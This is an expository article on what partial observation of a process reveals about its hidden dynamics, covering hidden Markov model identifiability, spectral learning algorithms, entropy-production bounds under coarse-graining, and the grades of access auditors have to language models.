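# What partial observation of a process can and cannot reveal about its hidden internal dynamics

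## Hidden processes, observed traces and what an observer can ask

In partial observation, an observer records only some of what a process does and tries to infer the rest. For example, a biophysicist can track a bead attached to a molecular motor but cannot see the chemical steps that move it, and an auditor can read a language model's text but cannot see the arithmetic that produced it. The hidden process is the full dynamics of the system, and the observed trace is the sequence of symbols, events or times that the observer records. How much the trace reveals depends on the system, the kind of record and, to a surprising degree, what the observer assumes beforehand.

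### Chains, maps and hidden states

A Markov chain is a random process that jumps among a set of states, where the next state depends only on the current one. In continuous time, each ordered pair of states i and j has a rate kᵢⱼ, meaning that a system in state i jumps to j with probability kᵢⱼ dt over a very short interval dt. If every state can be reached from every other, a finite chain settles into a steady state, in which it spends a fixed fraction pᵢ of its time in state i.

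Few real records look memoryless, but Seifert (2025), in *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories*, points out that the theory requires memorylessness only at some deeper level of description, which the experimenter need not be able to resolve. A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map from the full trajectories at that level to the observed traces. Examples include a camera that cannot distinguish two shapes of a molecule, a detector that registers only certain jumps, and an instrument that takes one reading a second. The observer has access only to the probability of each trace, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories mapped to it.

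Coarse-graining a Markov chain, whose next state depends only on its current one, usually creates memory in the observed readings. Suppose the chain has states 1, 2 and 3, and the instrument shows A for state 1 and B for the other two. While the display reads B, the time since it last read A can carry information about whether the system is in state 2 or state 3, and so about what will happen next.

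In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the current hidden state emits a visible symbol at each step, with fixed probabilities that depend on the state, and then the chain makes its next transition. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) defines an HMM by a number of hidden states n, a starting distribution over them, a table of transition probabilities and a table of output probabilities. The probability of a string of symbols is the sum of the contributions of every hidden path that could have emitted it. With three states and a string of twenty symbols, there are 3²⁰ such paths, about 3.5 billion, but a standard step-by-step method computes the same total quickly.

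### Irreversibility and the three-state ring

Several of the results that follow concern one property of a hidden process, namely how different it would look if time ran backwards. Measuring that takes a way to compare two probability distributions. Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a distribution p with another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

If one coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3, the relative entropy of the first to the second is (2/3) ln 2 + (1/3) ln (1/2) = (1/3) ln 2, or about 0.231. This is the average amount per toss of the first coin by which the log-likelihood ratio grows, where the ratio is the probability of the observed tosses under the first coin divided by their probability under the second. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The order generally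 matters. The relative entropy of a fair coin to one that lands heads with probability 0.9 is about 0.511, while the reverse comparison gives about 0.368.

A steady state has detailed balance if, for every pair of states, jumps from i to j are exactly as frequent as jumps from j to i, so that pᵢkᵢⱼ = pⱼkⱼᵢ. Systems in thermal equilibrium have this property, so there is no net circulation among their states. Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues explain in *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) that living matter breaks detailed balance. For example, molecular motors such as myosin and kinesin use energy from ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, to go through a cycle of shapes mostly in one direction. According to *An estimator of entropy production for partially accessible Markov networks* (2023), a single unbalanced link is enough to put a steady state out of equilibrium.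 Gnesotto and colleagues also warn that a system driven at the molecular level can look balanced at larger scales.

Entropy production puts a number on the imbalance. It is the relative entropy, per unit time, between the trajectories of a process and their time-reversals. For a Markov chain in its steady state Seifert gives it as

σ = Σ pᵢkᵢⱼ ln [pᵢkᵢⱼ / (pⱼkⱼᵢ)]

with the sum over all ordered pairs of states. Under detailed balance every logarithm vanishes and σ is zero.

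The running example is a ring of three states. From each state the system jumps clockwise at rate a = 2 and counter-clockwise at rate b = 1. By symmetry it spends a third of its time in each state, so every link carries 2/3 of a clockwise jump per unit time and 1/3 of a counter-clockwise one. Each link adds (2/3 − 1/3) ln 2 to the sum. The three together give

σ = (a − b) ln (a/b) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per unit time.

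*Unified thermodynamic-kinetic uncertainty relation* (2022) gives the same formula for a walker on an endless line, which is equivalent to the ring unrolled. The coin example leads to the same result. Each jump on the ring is clockwise with probability 2/3, but in a film run backwards it would be clockwise with probability 1/3. Each jump therefore gives a viewer, on average, 0.231 nats of evidence about which way the film is running. The ring makes three jumps per unit time, so the evidence grows at 0.693 nats per unit time.

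*Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation for Biomolecular Processes* (Barato and Seifert, 2015) describes a physical version of the ring, an enzyme that cycles through three states as it binds ATP, splits it and releases the products. A real enzyme would have six different rates. The cycle is driven by its affinity, the logarithm of the product of the forward rates divided by the product of the backward rates. For the ring, the affinity is ln 8, or 2.079. The ring makes one net turn every three units of time, so the affinity multiplied by the number of net turns per unit time is again 0.693.

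For the enzyme, in units where Boltzmann's constant is one, this number is the energy dissipated per unit time divided by the temperature. This interpretation requires a physical model. Seifert cautions that the same log-ratio, calculated for an arbitrary record with an arbitrary rule for reversing it, measures statistical irreversibility and need not be related to heat.

### The identified set

If an observer has unlimited data and knows every frequency in the observed trace exactly, any remaining uncertainty is due to the coarse-graining alone. The identified set contains every hidden process, within some assumed class, that would produce the observed statistics. In econometrics, Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls this set the sharp identification region and traces the underlying bounding methods back nearly a century. Molinari treats errors from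 having too little data as a separate, additional problem.

Whether an HMM is the only explanation of its outputs depends on the assumed class of models. Zubia and Jansen note that renaming an HMM's hidden states or adding dummy ones produces a different HMM with identical outputs. An HMM can therefore be the unique explanation only if the class limits the number of states and models that differ only in their labels count as the same. A model is identifiable when no other model in the class, apart from a relabelling of its states, gives the same output distribution.

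After observation, the identified set may contain a single process, many processes that share a bound on some quantity, or many processes with no bound on that quantity. All three can happen with the ring. Let the assumed class be three-state rings with the same unknown rates a and b at every state, and let entropy production be the quantity of interest.

An observer who sees every jump counts two clockwise jumps and one counter-clockwise jump per unit time. Only one ring is consistent with these counts, and its entropy production is 0.693.

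A second observer knows only that the enzyme makes an average of one product molecule every three units of time. This fixes a − b at 1 but does not determine a or b individually. Entropy production is then ln (1 + 1/b), which is always positive but approaches zero as b grows. If the observer also knows from chemistry that, say, the enzyme cannot make more than ten jumps per unit time, then b is at most 4.5 and entropy production is at least ln (5.5/4.5), or 0.201. This bound holds for all of the infinitely many rings consistent with what the observer knows.

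The third observer knows only the share of time the system spends in each state. That share is one third for every ring in the class, including the perfectly balanced ones, so the entropy production could be anything from zero upwards.

The figure of 0.201 depends on the limit of ten jumps as well as on the data, so any doubt about the limit also applies to the figure. For Molinari, the main discipline of the method is to start from the data alone and then report how each added assumption changes the set. She quotes Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 warning against choosing assumptions because they make the answer unique.

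A vacuous bound is true but excludes nothing that was possible before the observation. "Entropy production is at least zero" is vacuous because it holds for every process. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on prior knowledge. A lower bound of 0.201 adds nothing for someone who already knew from the enzyme's fuel consumption that the value exceeds 0.5. A bound can also be vacuous because the method is weak, even when the data are informative. Molinari distinguishes the identified set from an outer region, a larger set that contains it and is often easier to compute. An inequality that yields only an outer region may give a bound of zero when a better analysis of the same trace would give a positive one. The ring seen through two symbols, discussed in a later section, is a test of this.

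### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It writes one token at a time. The model takes in the text so far, including the prompt, as lists of numbers, and each layer uses learned weights to compute new lists, called activations. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

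Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, describes text generation in terms of hidden processes. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, a latent state hₜ is a fixed function of all the tokens y₁ to yₜ, and the next token is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on hₜ. Because each new token can depend on all the tokens before it, the token sequence is not a Markov chain.

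The scheme also differs from an HMM, at least on its face. In an HMM the hidden state changes randomly, and the emitted symbol does not affect later states. In a language model only the sampling of tokens is random, and each sampled token affects every later activation. Anyone with the weights and the text could recompute the activations, though in practice only approximately. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that real services do not return exactly the same probabilities each time. For an observer with only the text, the main thing hidden is the function that maps tokens to activations.

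### Grades of access

Black-box access is access to only a model's inputs and outputs. It has three grades, which differ in how much an observer can infer from them. The least informative is sampled text, such as a log of other people's conversations with the model.

Token probabilities reveal more than a single sampled token because they also show which other tokens might have come up. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) treats disclosure as a scale on which the provider reveals probabilities for the m most likely tokens, with m ranging from zero (text alone) to the whole vocabulary. Commercial services that disclose probabilities do so for only a few candidate tokens at a time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, could return between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token.

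In the remaining grade, the observer chooses the prompts and sees the replies. The observer can therefore run experiments, such as changing one word of a prompt to see what happens to the reply. This does not require token probabilities, since an auditor may choose every prompt and get back only text.

White-box access means access to a model's weights or internal activations. It is uncommon outside the companies that build the models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

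Other writers draw these lines differently, and the meaning of "grey-box" in particular is worth checking in each source. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count log-probabilities, some activations and the ability to fine-tune the model as grey-box access, but count the model's raw written reasoning as black-box. Under the definition above, log-probabilities are black-box because they are outputs of the computation. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator is typically a company that deploys someone else's model and holds its prompts, server logs and records of tool use. Two audits could therefore both be grey-box without sharing any kind of evidence.

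### Three views and their assumptions

Three bodies of work answer the question of what a trace reveals, and each tends towards a different one of the three results.

The view that outputs determine the hidden process assumes that the process belongs to a narrow class, typically HMMs with a known number of states and some conditions on their probability tables. Within that class, identifiability theorems can show that the identified set contains only one process, up to relabelling of the states.

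Using outputs to bound hidden irreversibility from below requires much weaker assumptions about the system. Seifert assumes only that the dynamics are memoryless at some unseen level, with any number of states, and that the coarse-graining treats time reversal consistently. The tradeoff is that this approach does not recover the process and gives only a general lower bound on its entropy production.

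The view that outputs leave the mechanism open admits any internal computation that fits the outputs, and finds that very different ones do.

A theorem from one of these views does not refute a theorem from another, because they concern different classes of processes. For example, a trace may be consistent with exactly one process that has three hidden states, but with many processes if up to thirty are allowed.

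## The view that outputs determine the hidden process

The question of when outputs determine a hidden chain dates from the 1950s. Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, considered a chain with four hidden states and a display that reads 0 in states 1 and 2 and reads 1 in states 3 and 4. They proved that, outside some special cases, the probabilities of eight short strings (0, 00, 000, 010, 0000, 0010, 0100 and 0110) determine the probability of every longer string. An observer who knows how often each four-symbol string occurs can therefore learn nothing more from the display.

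Eight numbers are still not enough to recover the chain. A four-state transition matrix has twelve free entries, because each row must add up to one. A typical matrix therefore belongs to a family with at least four free parameters, and every member of the family produces the same statistics of zeros and ones.

In 1969, Petrie obtained a much more favourable result for HMMs, whose states emit symbols at random. According to *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009), Petrie proved that almost every HMM with a given number of hidden states is identifiable. The proof requires that every state can emit every symbol and that at least one state emits all the symbols with different probabilities. The transition matrix must be invertible and have only one steady state, and a further rank condition excludes models with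 redundant states.

The two results are compatible. In Blackwell and Koopmans's set-up, states 1 and 2 always show 0 and never 1, so Petrie's theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover any instrument that merges hidden states without noise, such as the display in the previous section that shows A for one state and B for the other two.

### Strict, generic and local identifiability

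Allman and colleagues call a class of models strictly identifiable if any two parameter settings that differ by more than a relabeling of the states give different output distributions.

Generic identifiability allows exceptions, as long as they all satisfy some polynomial equation that most parameter settings do not. The exceptions have zero volume in parameter space, just as a line has zero area in a plane. Local identifiability requires only that no other nearby setting gives the same outputs, so a distant one may still do so.

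Counting parameters does not settle which of these holds. Allman and colleagues cite a model by Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. Infinitely many parameter settings lead to each typical distribution that the model can produce, even though it has only 14 parameters and the distributions of four such variables form a 15-dimensional space. This happens because the distributions that the model can produce fill only 13 of those dimensions.

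Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability is usually enough for data analysis, since parameters drawn at random have zero probability of falling in the exceptional set. This argument is persuasive when nothing pushes the parameters towards that set, but it is weaker when a system's design or physics imposes exact equalities, as in the noiseless display. Allman and colleagues themselves warn that fixing some parameters in advance could confine a model to the exceptions, and they check separately that their theorem still holds under one such restriction.

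### Two hidden states behind a noisy display

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, high and low. At each step it switches states with probability 0.1. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in the high state and 0.2 in the low state. A single symbol gives little information about the state, but nearby symbols tend to match because the machine rarely switches.

The covariance of two symbols measures this tendency. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average symbol is 0.5 overall, 0.3 higher in the high state and 0.3 lower in the low state. Since the emission noise is independent at each step, only the hidden states link one symbol to another. Each step multiplies that link by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the covariance of symbols k steps apart is

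Cov(yₜ, yₜ₊ₖ) = 0.3² × 0.8ᵏ = 0.09 × 0.8ᵏ.

The observer can recover the whole machine from the covariances of its outputs, which are 0.072, 0.0576 and about 0.0461 at lags 1, 2 and 3. Each is 0.8 times the one before, and this ratio measures how strongly the hidden state persists. If both states are equally likely to persist, each does so with probability (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. Extending the sequence back to lag 0 gives 0.09, whose square root is 0.3, so one state emits a 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

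The same numbers show that the symbols themselves do not form a Markov chain. The variance of a symbol is 0.25, so the correlation at lag 1 is 0.072/0.25 = 0.288. In a two-symbol Markov chain, the covariance would be multiplied by 0.288 at each step, which would make it about 0.021 at lag 2. The actual value is almost three times as large.

The calculation relied on the symmetry between the two states, which persist equally and so each occupy half the time. In general, if the states occupy fractions π₁ and π₂ of the time, their probabilities of emitting a 1 differ by d, and their persistence probabilities sum to 1 + λ, then the covariance at lag k is π₁π₂d²λᵏ. The mean and the covariances supply three numbers, but the machine has four unknowns. Knowing the symmetry removes one unknown by setting π₁ to one half.

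If the machine need not be symmetric, other machines can produce the same pair statistics. One such machine spends 36% of its time in a state that persists with probability 0.872 and emits a 1 with probability 0.9. Its other state persists with probability 0.928 and emits a 1 with probability 0.275. The average symbol is again 0.5 and the covariance at lag k is again 0.09 × 0.8ᵏ, so no amount of data on pairs of symbols, however far apart, can distinguish this machine from the original.

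Triples of consecutive outputs can distinguish the two machines. The string 111 has probability 0.2258 in the original and 0.2359 in the rival. The difference comes from a third-order statistic, the average product of three consecutive deviations from the mean, which equals λ²π₁π₂(π₂ − π₁)d³. It is zero for the original, which is symmetric, and about 0.0101 for the rival. An observer who measures this statistic no longer needs to assume that the states persist equally.

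### Why three consecutive symbols can suffice

The argument for triples extends to any number of hidden states r. Because the hidden chain is memoryless, the three symbols are independent of one another once the hidden state at the middle step is given. The probability of the string x, y, z is therefore

P(x, y, z) = Σᵢ πᵢ aᵢ(x) bᵢ(y) cᵢ(z),

with the sum over the possible middle states i. Here πᵢ is the fraction of time spent in state i, bᵢ(y) is the probability that state i emits y, and aᵢ(x) and cᵢ(z) are the probabilities that the symbols just before and just after are x and z.

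These probabilities form a three-way tensor, a table with three indices instead of a matrix's two. The formula breaks the tensor into r simple pieces, one for each hidden state. If no other set of r pieces gives the same tensor, the observer can work out the pieces from the frequencies of triples.

A table of probabilities for pairs of outputs fits many descriptions of the hidden states. The table is a matrix, and one such description writes it as a product of two smaller matrices, C and D. For any invertible matrix S, CS and S⁻¹D multiply to the same table, and many choices of S give entries that are valid probabilities.

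In the 1970s Kruskal found a condition under which a three-way tensor has only one decomposition. Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the matrices whose rows are the distributions aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. This is stricter than ordinary rank. A matrix with three rows, two of them identical, can have rank 2, but its Kruskal rank is 1. As Allman and colleagues state the theorem, the tensor determines all three matrices, up to reordering and rescaling of their rows, if

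I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

When the matrix entries are probabilities, each row must add up to one, which rules out rescaling and leaves only the labels of the states ambiguous. If the rows of each matrix are linearly independent, every Kruskal rank equals r, and the condition holds whenever there are at least two hidden states.

In some cases ordinary algebra is enough to find the decomposition. *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) covers the case where two of the matrices have rank r and the third has a Kruskal rank of at least 2. One can then find the parameters by computing the roots of polynomials of degree r and solving linear equations.

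The two-state machine needs only a quadratic. Let T be the table of the first and third symbols of every triple, and let T₁ be the same table restricted to triples whose middle symbol is 1. With rows and columns in the order 1, 0, the machine gives

T = [0.3076, 0.1924; 0.1924, 0.3076]

T₁ = [0.2258, 0.0962; 0.0962, 0.0818].

Each hidden state contributes a term to T, and T₁ contains the same term multiplied by that state's probability of emitting a 1. If z equals this probability for one of the states, that state's term cancels in T₁ − zT, leaving a matrix with determinant zero. Setting the determinant to zero, without assuming any symmetry, gives z² − z + 0.16 = 0, whose roots are 0.8 and 0.2. For the rival machine, the same method gives z² − 1.175z + 0.2475 = 0, with roots 0.9 and 0.275.

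The transition probabilities follow from the distribution of the next symbol. In the original machine, a 1 follows the high state with probability 0.74. If the high state persists with probability p, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) must equal 0.74, so p is 0.9.

### The conditions and the length of the window

*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) gives conditions under which the distribution of three consecutive outputs determines the transition matrix and all the emission distributions, up to relabelling of the hidden states. The conditions are that the observer knows the number of hidden states, the chain is stationary (it starts in its steady state), the transition matrix has full rank (no row is a weighted sum of the others), and the states' emission distributions are linearly independent.

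The theorem does not assume that the emissions follow a bell curve or any other standard shape. If each hidden state were drawn independently, as in an ordinary mixture, the observer could not separate the emission distributions without further information. Gassiat and colleagues stress that the dependence between successive outputs makes these distributions separable.

Linear independence is a demanding condition when the alphabet is small. Two visible symbols allow at most two linearly independent emission distributions, so three symbols in a row cannot meet the conditions for a chain with ten hidden states that emits only zeros and ones. Allman and colleagues get round this by treating a block of k symbols before the middle one as a single composite symbol, and doing the same with the k symbols after it. With κ visible symbols, they prove generic identifiability from 2k + 1 consecutive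 symbols as long as the binomial coefficient C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) is at least r. For ten hidden states the formula gives these windows:

| Visible symbols | Consecutive symbols that suffice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 |

A larger alphabet shortens the window because each symbol distinguishes more possibilities.

Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, replace linear independence of the emission distributions with the weaker condition that they all differ. In their financial example, a market has calm, intermediate and turbulent states. The distribution of price changes in the intermediate state could plausibly be a mixture of the other two, in which case the three distributions are distinct but not linearly independent.

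For K hidden states, their theorem requires 2K + 1 consecutive outputs from a stationary chain. The chain must have a full-rank transition matrix and be ergodic, meaning here that it can reach every state and does not cycle with a fixed period. If the chain may start from any distribution, (2K + 1)(K² − 2K + 2) + 1 consecutive outputs suffice. For two hidden states, this is 11 outputs, compared with 5 for a stationary chain. For ten, it is 1,723 compared with 21.

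These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so shorter windows may also work. Zubia and Jansen point out that most published criteria are likewise only sufficient, so a model that fails one may still be identifiable, and determining exactly whether it is can be computationally hard.

### From the theorem to an algorithm

A uniqueness theorem does not by itself provide a method for finding the hidden process. The usual method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, starts from a guess about the parameters, calculates which hidden states probably produced the data, and adjusts the parameters to fit. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving, and it can stop at a poor estimate that no small adjustment improves.

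In *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008) use only the frequencies of single visible symbols, pairs and triples, without guessing about hidden states. They assume that there are m hidden states and at least m visible symbols, that every state has a positive starting probability, and that the transition matrix T and the emission matrix O both have rank m.

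It begins with the table of consecutive pairs, P₂₁, which factors as

P₂₁ = O T diag(π) Oᵀ,

where diag(π) is a diagonal matrix of the starting probabilities. Under the rank condition this table has rank exactly m, however large the alphabet. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix, then yields a matrix U that reduces each column of symbol frequencies to m numbers without losing any information about the hidden states.

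The next step uses the triples. For each symbol x, let P₃ₓ₁ be the table of first and third symbols in triples whose middle symbol is x. The algorithm computes

Bₓ = (UᵀP₃ₓ₁)(UᵀP₂₁)⁺,

where ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. Hsu and colleagues prove that Bₓ = (UᵀO)Aₓ(UᵀO)⁻¹. The matrix Aₓ is the true operator for x, which combines the chance that each state emits x with the transition that follows. Bₓ is therefore the same operator in different coordinates. When the observer multiplies the operators for a string of symbols, the changes of coordinates cancel, and the product gives the correct probability for a string of any length.

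With exact frequencies, the algorithm recovers the full output distribution. It also tracks m numbers that are a fixed linear transformation of the belief state (the probabilities an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states given the symbols seen so far). It does not recover the transition and emission probabilities. Hsu and colleagues describe an extra step that does, adapted from Mossel and Roch, but they consider it generally unstable.

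The guarantee requires a sample size that grows polynomially as the relevant matrices approach a loss of rank, so learning is slow when hidden states are nearly indistinguishable. Errors in the estimated probability of a whole string build up with its length, but errors in predicting the next symbol need not, because each new symbol gives new information about the hidden state. In practice, some of the computed probabilities can also be negative or greater than one.

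Models with more hidden states than visible symbols or measured features are common in practice, but the basic algorithm does not cover them. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, mention speech recognisers that reduce sound to 39 numbers at a time but use far more hidden states. Kruskal's theorem can apply to such models, but only if the observer knows the tensor exactly. Bhaskara and colleagues prove a robust version, in which close tensors have close decompositions, provided the rows are independent by a clear margin. For many such models, a number of samples polynomial in the size of the model is then enough.

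*The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (Vinayagasothy, Haddis and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorems of Gassiat and of Alexandrovich to establish identifiability for a model in which each output is a whole grid of pluses and minuses. The paper reports both good and bad recovery of the hidden process. In one simulation with good recovery, a chain with two hidden states, each with persistence 0.9, produced 600 grids of nine cells. Maximum likelihood fitting estimated the persistences as 0.924 and 0.923 and reconstructed the sequence of hidden states almost perfectly.

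Another simulation had 1,024 cells and three hidden states that differed only slightly in how strongly neighbouring cells aligned. A model with six parameters for the grid recovered much of the hidden sequence from 600 steps, with an agreement score of 0.646, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A version with 9,024 grid parameters scored 0.004. Vinayagasothy and colleagues attribute the failure partly to fits that stopped at poor local solutions, which can happen even when a model is identifiable.

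### What the result assumes

Allman and colleagues say that knowing the number of hidden states is crucial to their use of Kruskal's theorem. But Alexandrovich and colleagues show that the outputs also determine this number if every model under consideration has an ergodic, full-rank transition matrix and distinct emission distributions. Under the rank condition of Hsu and colleagues, the observer can find the number from the rank of the pair table.

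Both routes assume full rank, and the outputs cannot confirm that the true process has it. In the two-state machine, for example, the high state could be a pair of states that emit a 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, with a fair coin choosing between them at every step spent in the pair. The machine would then have three hidden states and a transition matrix of rank 2, but its outputs would have exactly the same distribution. Hsu and colleagues report later work by Siddiqi, Boots and Gordon showing that the operators learned by the Hsu algorithm describe every HMM whose transition matrix has rank m, including those with more than m states. An observer who finds a rank of 2 therefore knows the size of the smallest linear predictor, but needs outside knowledge to conclude that the machine has two states.

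Stationarity involves two separate assumptions. The first is that the chain starts in its steady state. Vinayagasothy and colleagues regard this as unrealistic in practice, and Alexandrovich and colleagues avoid it by using longer windows. The second is that the transition and emission probabilities stay the same throughout the record, and all of these theorems depend on it. Suppose the two-state machine had a persistence of 0.9 for the first half of a long record and 0.7 for the second. The covariance at lag k over the whole record would be 0.045 × 0.8ᵏ + 0.045 × 0.4ᵏ. The ratio between covariances at successive lags would then rise from 0.67 to 0.72 and continue towards 0.8, and an observer who assumed constant probabilities would infer more than two hidden states.

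## The view that outputs bound hidden irreversibility from below

Theorems that recover a hidden chain from its outputs assume either a limit on the number of hidden states or a condition on the ranks of the chain's tables. An experimenter who tracks a bead on a molecular motor can rarely be sure that either assumption holds. Stochastic thermodynamics, the study of heat, work and entropy in small fluctuating systems, can set a lower limit on a hidden process's dissipation without these assumptions.

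### Splitting entropy production by trace

Let γ be a full trajectory of duration T, and let γ* be the same trajectory run backwards. In this notation, the entropy production of a system in a steady state is

σ = (1/T) Σ p(γ) ln [p(γ) / p(γ*)].

The next step is to group the trajectories by the trace Γ that each one produces. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its trace multiplied by the probability of the trajectory given that trace, so p(γ) = p(Γ) p(γ|Γ). If the backward trajectory always produces the backward trace Γ*, then p(γ*) = p(Γ*) p(γ*|Γ*) as well. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the formula splits in two:

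σ = (1/T) Σ p(Γ) ln [p(Γ) / p(Γ*)] + (1/T) Σ p(Γ) D(p(γ|Γ) ‖ p(γ*|Γ*)),

where both sums now run over traces. The first term, the trace irreversibility, contains only the probabilities of traces, which the observer can measure. The second is an average of relative entropies and so is never negative. The trace irreversibility is therefore a lower bound on σ.

The second term is the average amount of evidence that the hidden details would add, beyond the trace, about whether the process is running forward or in reverse. It is zero only if every hidden trajectory is as likely, given its trace, as the reversed trajectory is given the reversed trace. The inequality sets no limit on how large this term can be, so it gives no upper bound on σ.

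In *Identifying nonequilibrium degrees of freedom in high-dimensional stochastic systems*, Ji, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to classify whether pairs of successive states were in their true order or reversed. For a Markov process, the log-odds that an ideal classifier assigns to the true order, averaged over the data, equal the entropy production. For two beads joined by a spring and held at different temperatures, the estimates were within 10% of the true value across six orders of magnitude. With 16 beads, two learned numbers summarizing each state captured a quarter of the entropy production.

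Kawai, Parrondo and Van den Broeck (2007), in *Dissipation*, showed that the work dissipated in driving a system equals the temperature times a relative entropy between the forward and backward processes, and that coarse-graining the relative entropy still gives a lower bound on that work. Gomez-Marin, Parrondo and Van den Broeck (2008), in *Lower bounds on dissipation upon coarse graining*, derived such bounds for observers who measure only some of the variables or only at some times. Esposito (2012), in *Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining*, examined how coarse-graining affects stochastic thermodynamics as a whole.

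### State-lumping

In the simplest coarse-graining, state-lumping, the instrument shows the same symbol for several hidden states. The observer measures how often the display changes from each symbol I to each other symbol J. This flow, νᵢⱼ with capital subscripts understood, is the sum of pᵢkᵢⱼ over all the hidden links from a state shown as I to a state shown as J. Putting the flows into the formula for a Markov chain gives the apparent entropy production:

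σ_app = Σ ν(I→J) ln [ν(I→J) / ν(J→I)].

The proof that σ_app cannot exceed σ has two steps. The first is to leave out the links inside each lump. The two directions of such a link, with flows x and y, together contribute (x − y) ln (x/y) to σ. This is never negative, so leaving out these links cannot raise the total.

The second step merges all the links between the same two lumps. Let their flows in one direction be a₁, a₂ and so on, with sum A, and let the opposite flows be b₁, b₂ and so on, with sum B. Dividing each flow by its total gives two probability distributions, a/A and b/B, and

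Σ aₙ ln (aₙ/bₙ) = A ln (A/B) + A D(a/A ‖ b/B).

Since relative entropy is never negative, the left side is at least A ln (A/B). This is the log-sum inequality, and its proof uses the same split into an observable term and a remainder. For example, suppose one link carries three jumps forward and one back per unit time, and a parallel link carries one each way. Counted separately, the links contribute a total of 2 ln 3, or 2.197. An observer who cannot distinguish them counts four jumps forward and two back and gets 2 ln 2, or 1.386.

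A six-state version of the three-state ring shows the loss from the first step. The clockwise rate is again 2 and the counter-clockwise rate 1, so the entropy production is still ln 2, or 0.693. The display shows A for states 1 and 2, B for 3 and 4, and C for 5 and 6. Each link has on average 1/3 of a clockwise jump and 1/6 of a counter-clockwise jump per unit time. Only three of the six links change the display, so the apparent entropy production is 3 × (1/3 − 1/6) ln 2, or 0.347, half the true value.

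σ_app can also be read as the smallest entropy production of any Markov model that reproduces the fraction of time each symbol is displayed and the flows between symbols, an interpretation Seifert credits to Skinner and Dunkel. An observer with only those statistics therefore cannot derive a tighter lower bound. Skinner and Dunkel obtained tighter bounds from real data by also measuring how often each pair of successive changes occurs, then searching numerically for the fitting model with the lowest entropy production.

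### Blocks of symbols

Longer patterns contain more of the evidence. Roldán and Parrondo (2010), in *Estimating dissipation from single stationary trajectories*, showed how to use them when the observer has a single long record of a steady state. For every block of k successive symbols, the observer compares its frequency with that of the same block in reverse:

Dₖ = Σ p(x₁, …, xₖ) ln [p(x₁, …, xₖ) / p(xₖ, …, x₁)].

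Dₖ cannot fall as k grows, because ignoring the last symbol of each block is a coarse-graining, and coarse-graining never increases relative entropy. Longer blocks can also reveal asymmetries that shorter ones miss. For large k, Dₖ/k approaches the trace irreversibility per symbol. The slope Dₖ − Dₖ₋₁ has the same limit and converges faster, so Roldán and Parrondo (2012) use it as their estimate in *Entropy production and Kullback-Leibler divergence between stationary trajectories of discrete systems*.

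In the six-state ring, we can list the symbols in the order they appear, without the times. Two thirds of the changes are clockwise, so D₂ = (1/3) ln 2, or 0.231. Among blocks of three, the clockwise ones (ABC, BCA and CAB) have a total probability of 8/21, and their reversals have a total probability of 1/21. Blocks such as ABA read the same both ways and contribute nothing. D₃ is therefore (7/21) ln 8, or 0.693, and the slope D₃ − D₂ is 0.462 per change. The display changes 1.5 times per unit time, so this slope gives 0.693 per unit time, which equals the full entropy production.

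Pairs gave only half because they miss how the next change in the display depends on the previous one. The system enters B at state 3 from A and at state 4 from C. Blocks of three capture that dependence completely, and longer blocks add nothing. In this case the coarse-graining itself loses no evidence about the direction of time, because the order of the symbols reveals the net number of turns, which determines the entropy produced apart from small corrections at the two ends of the record.

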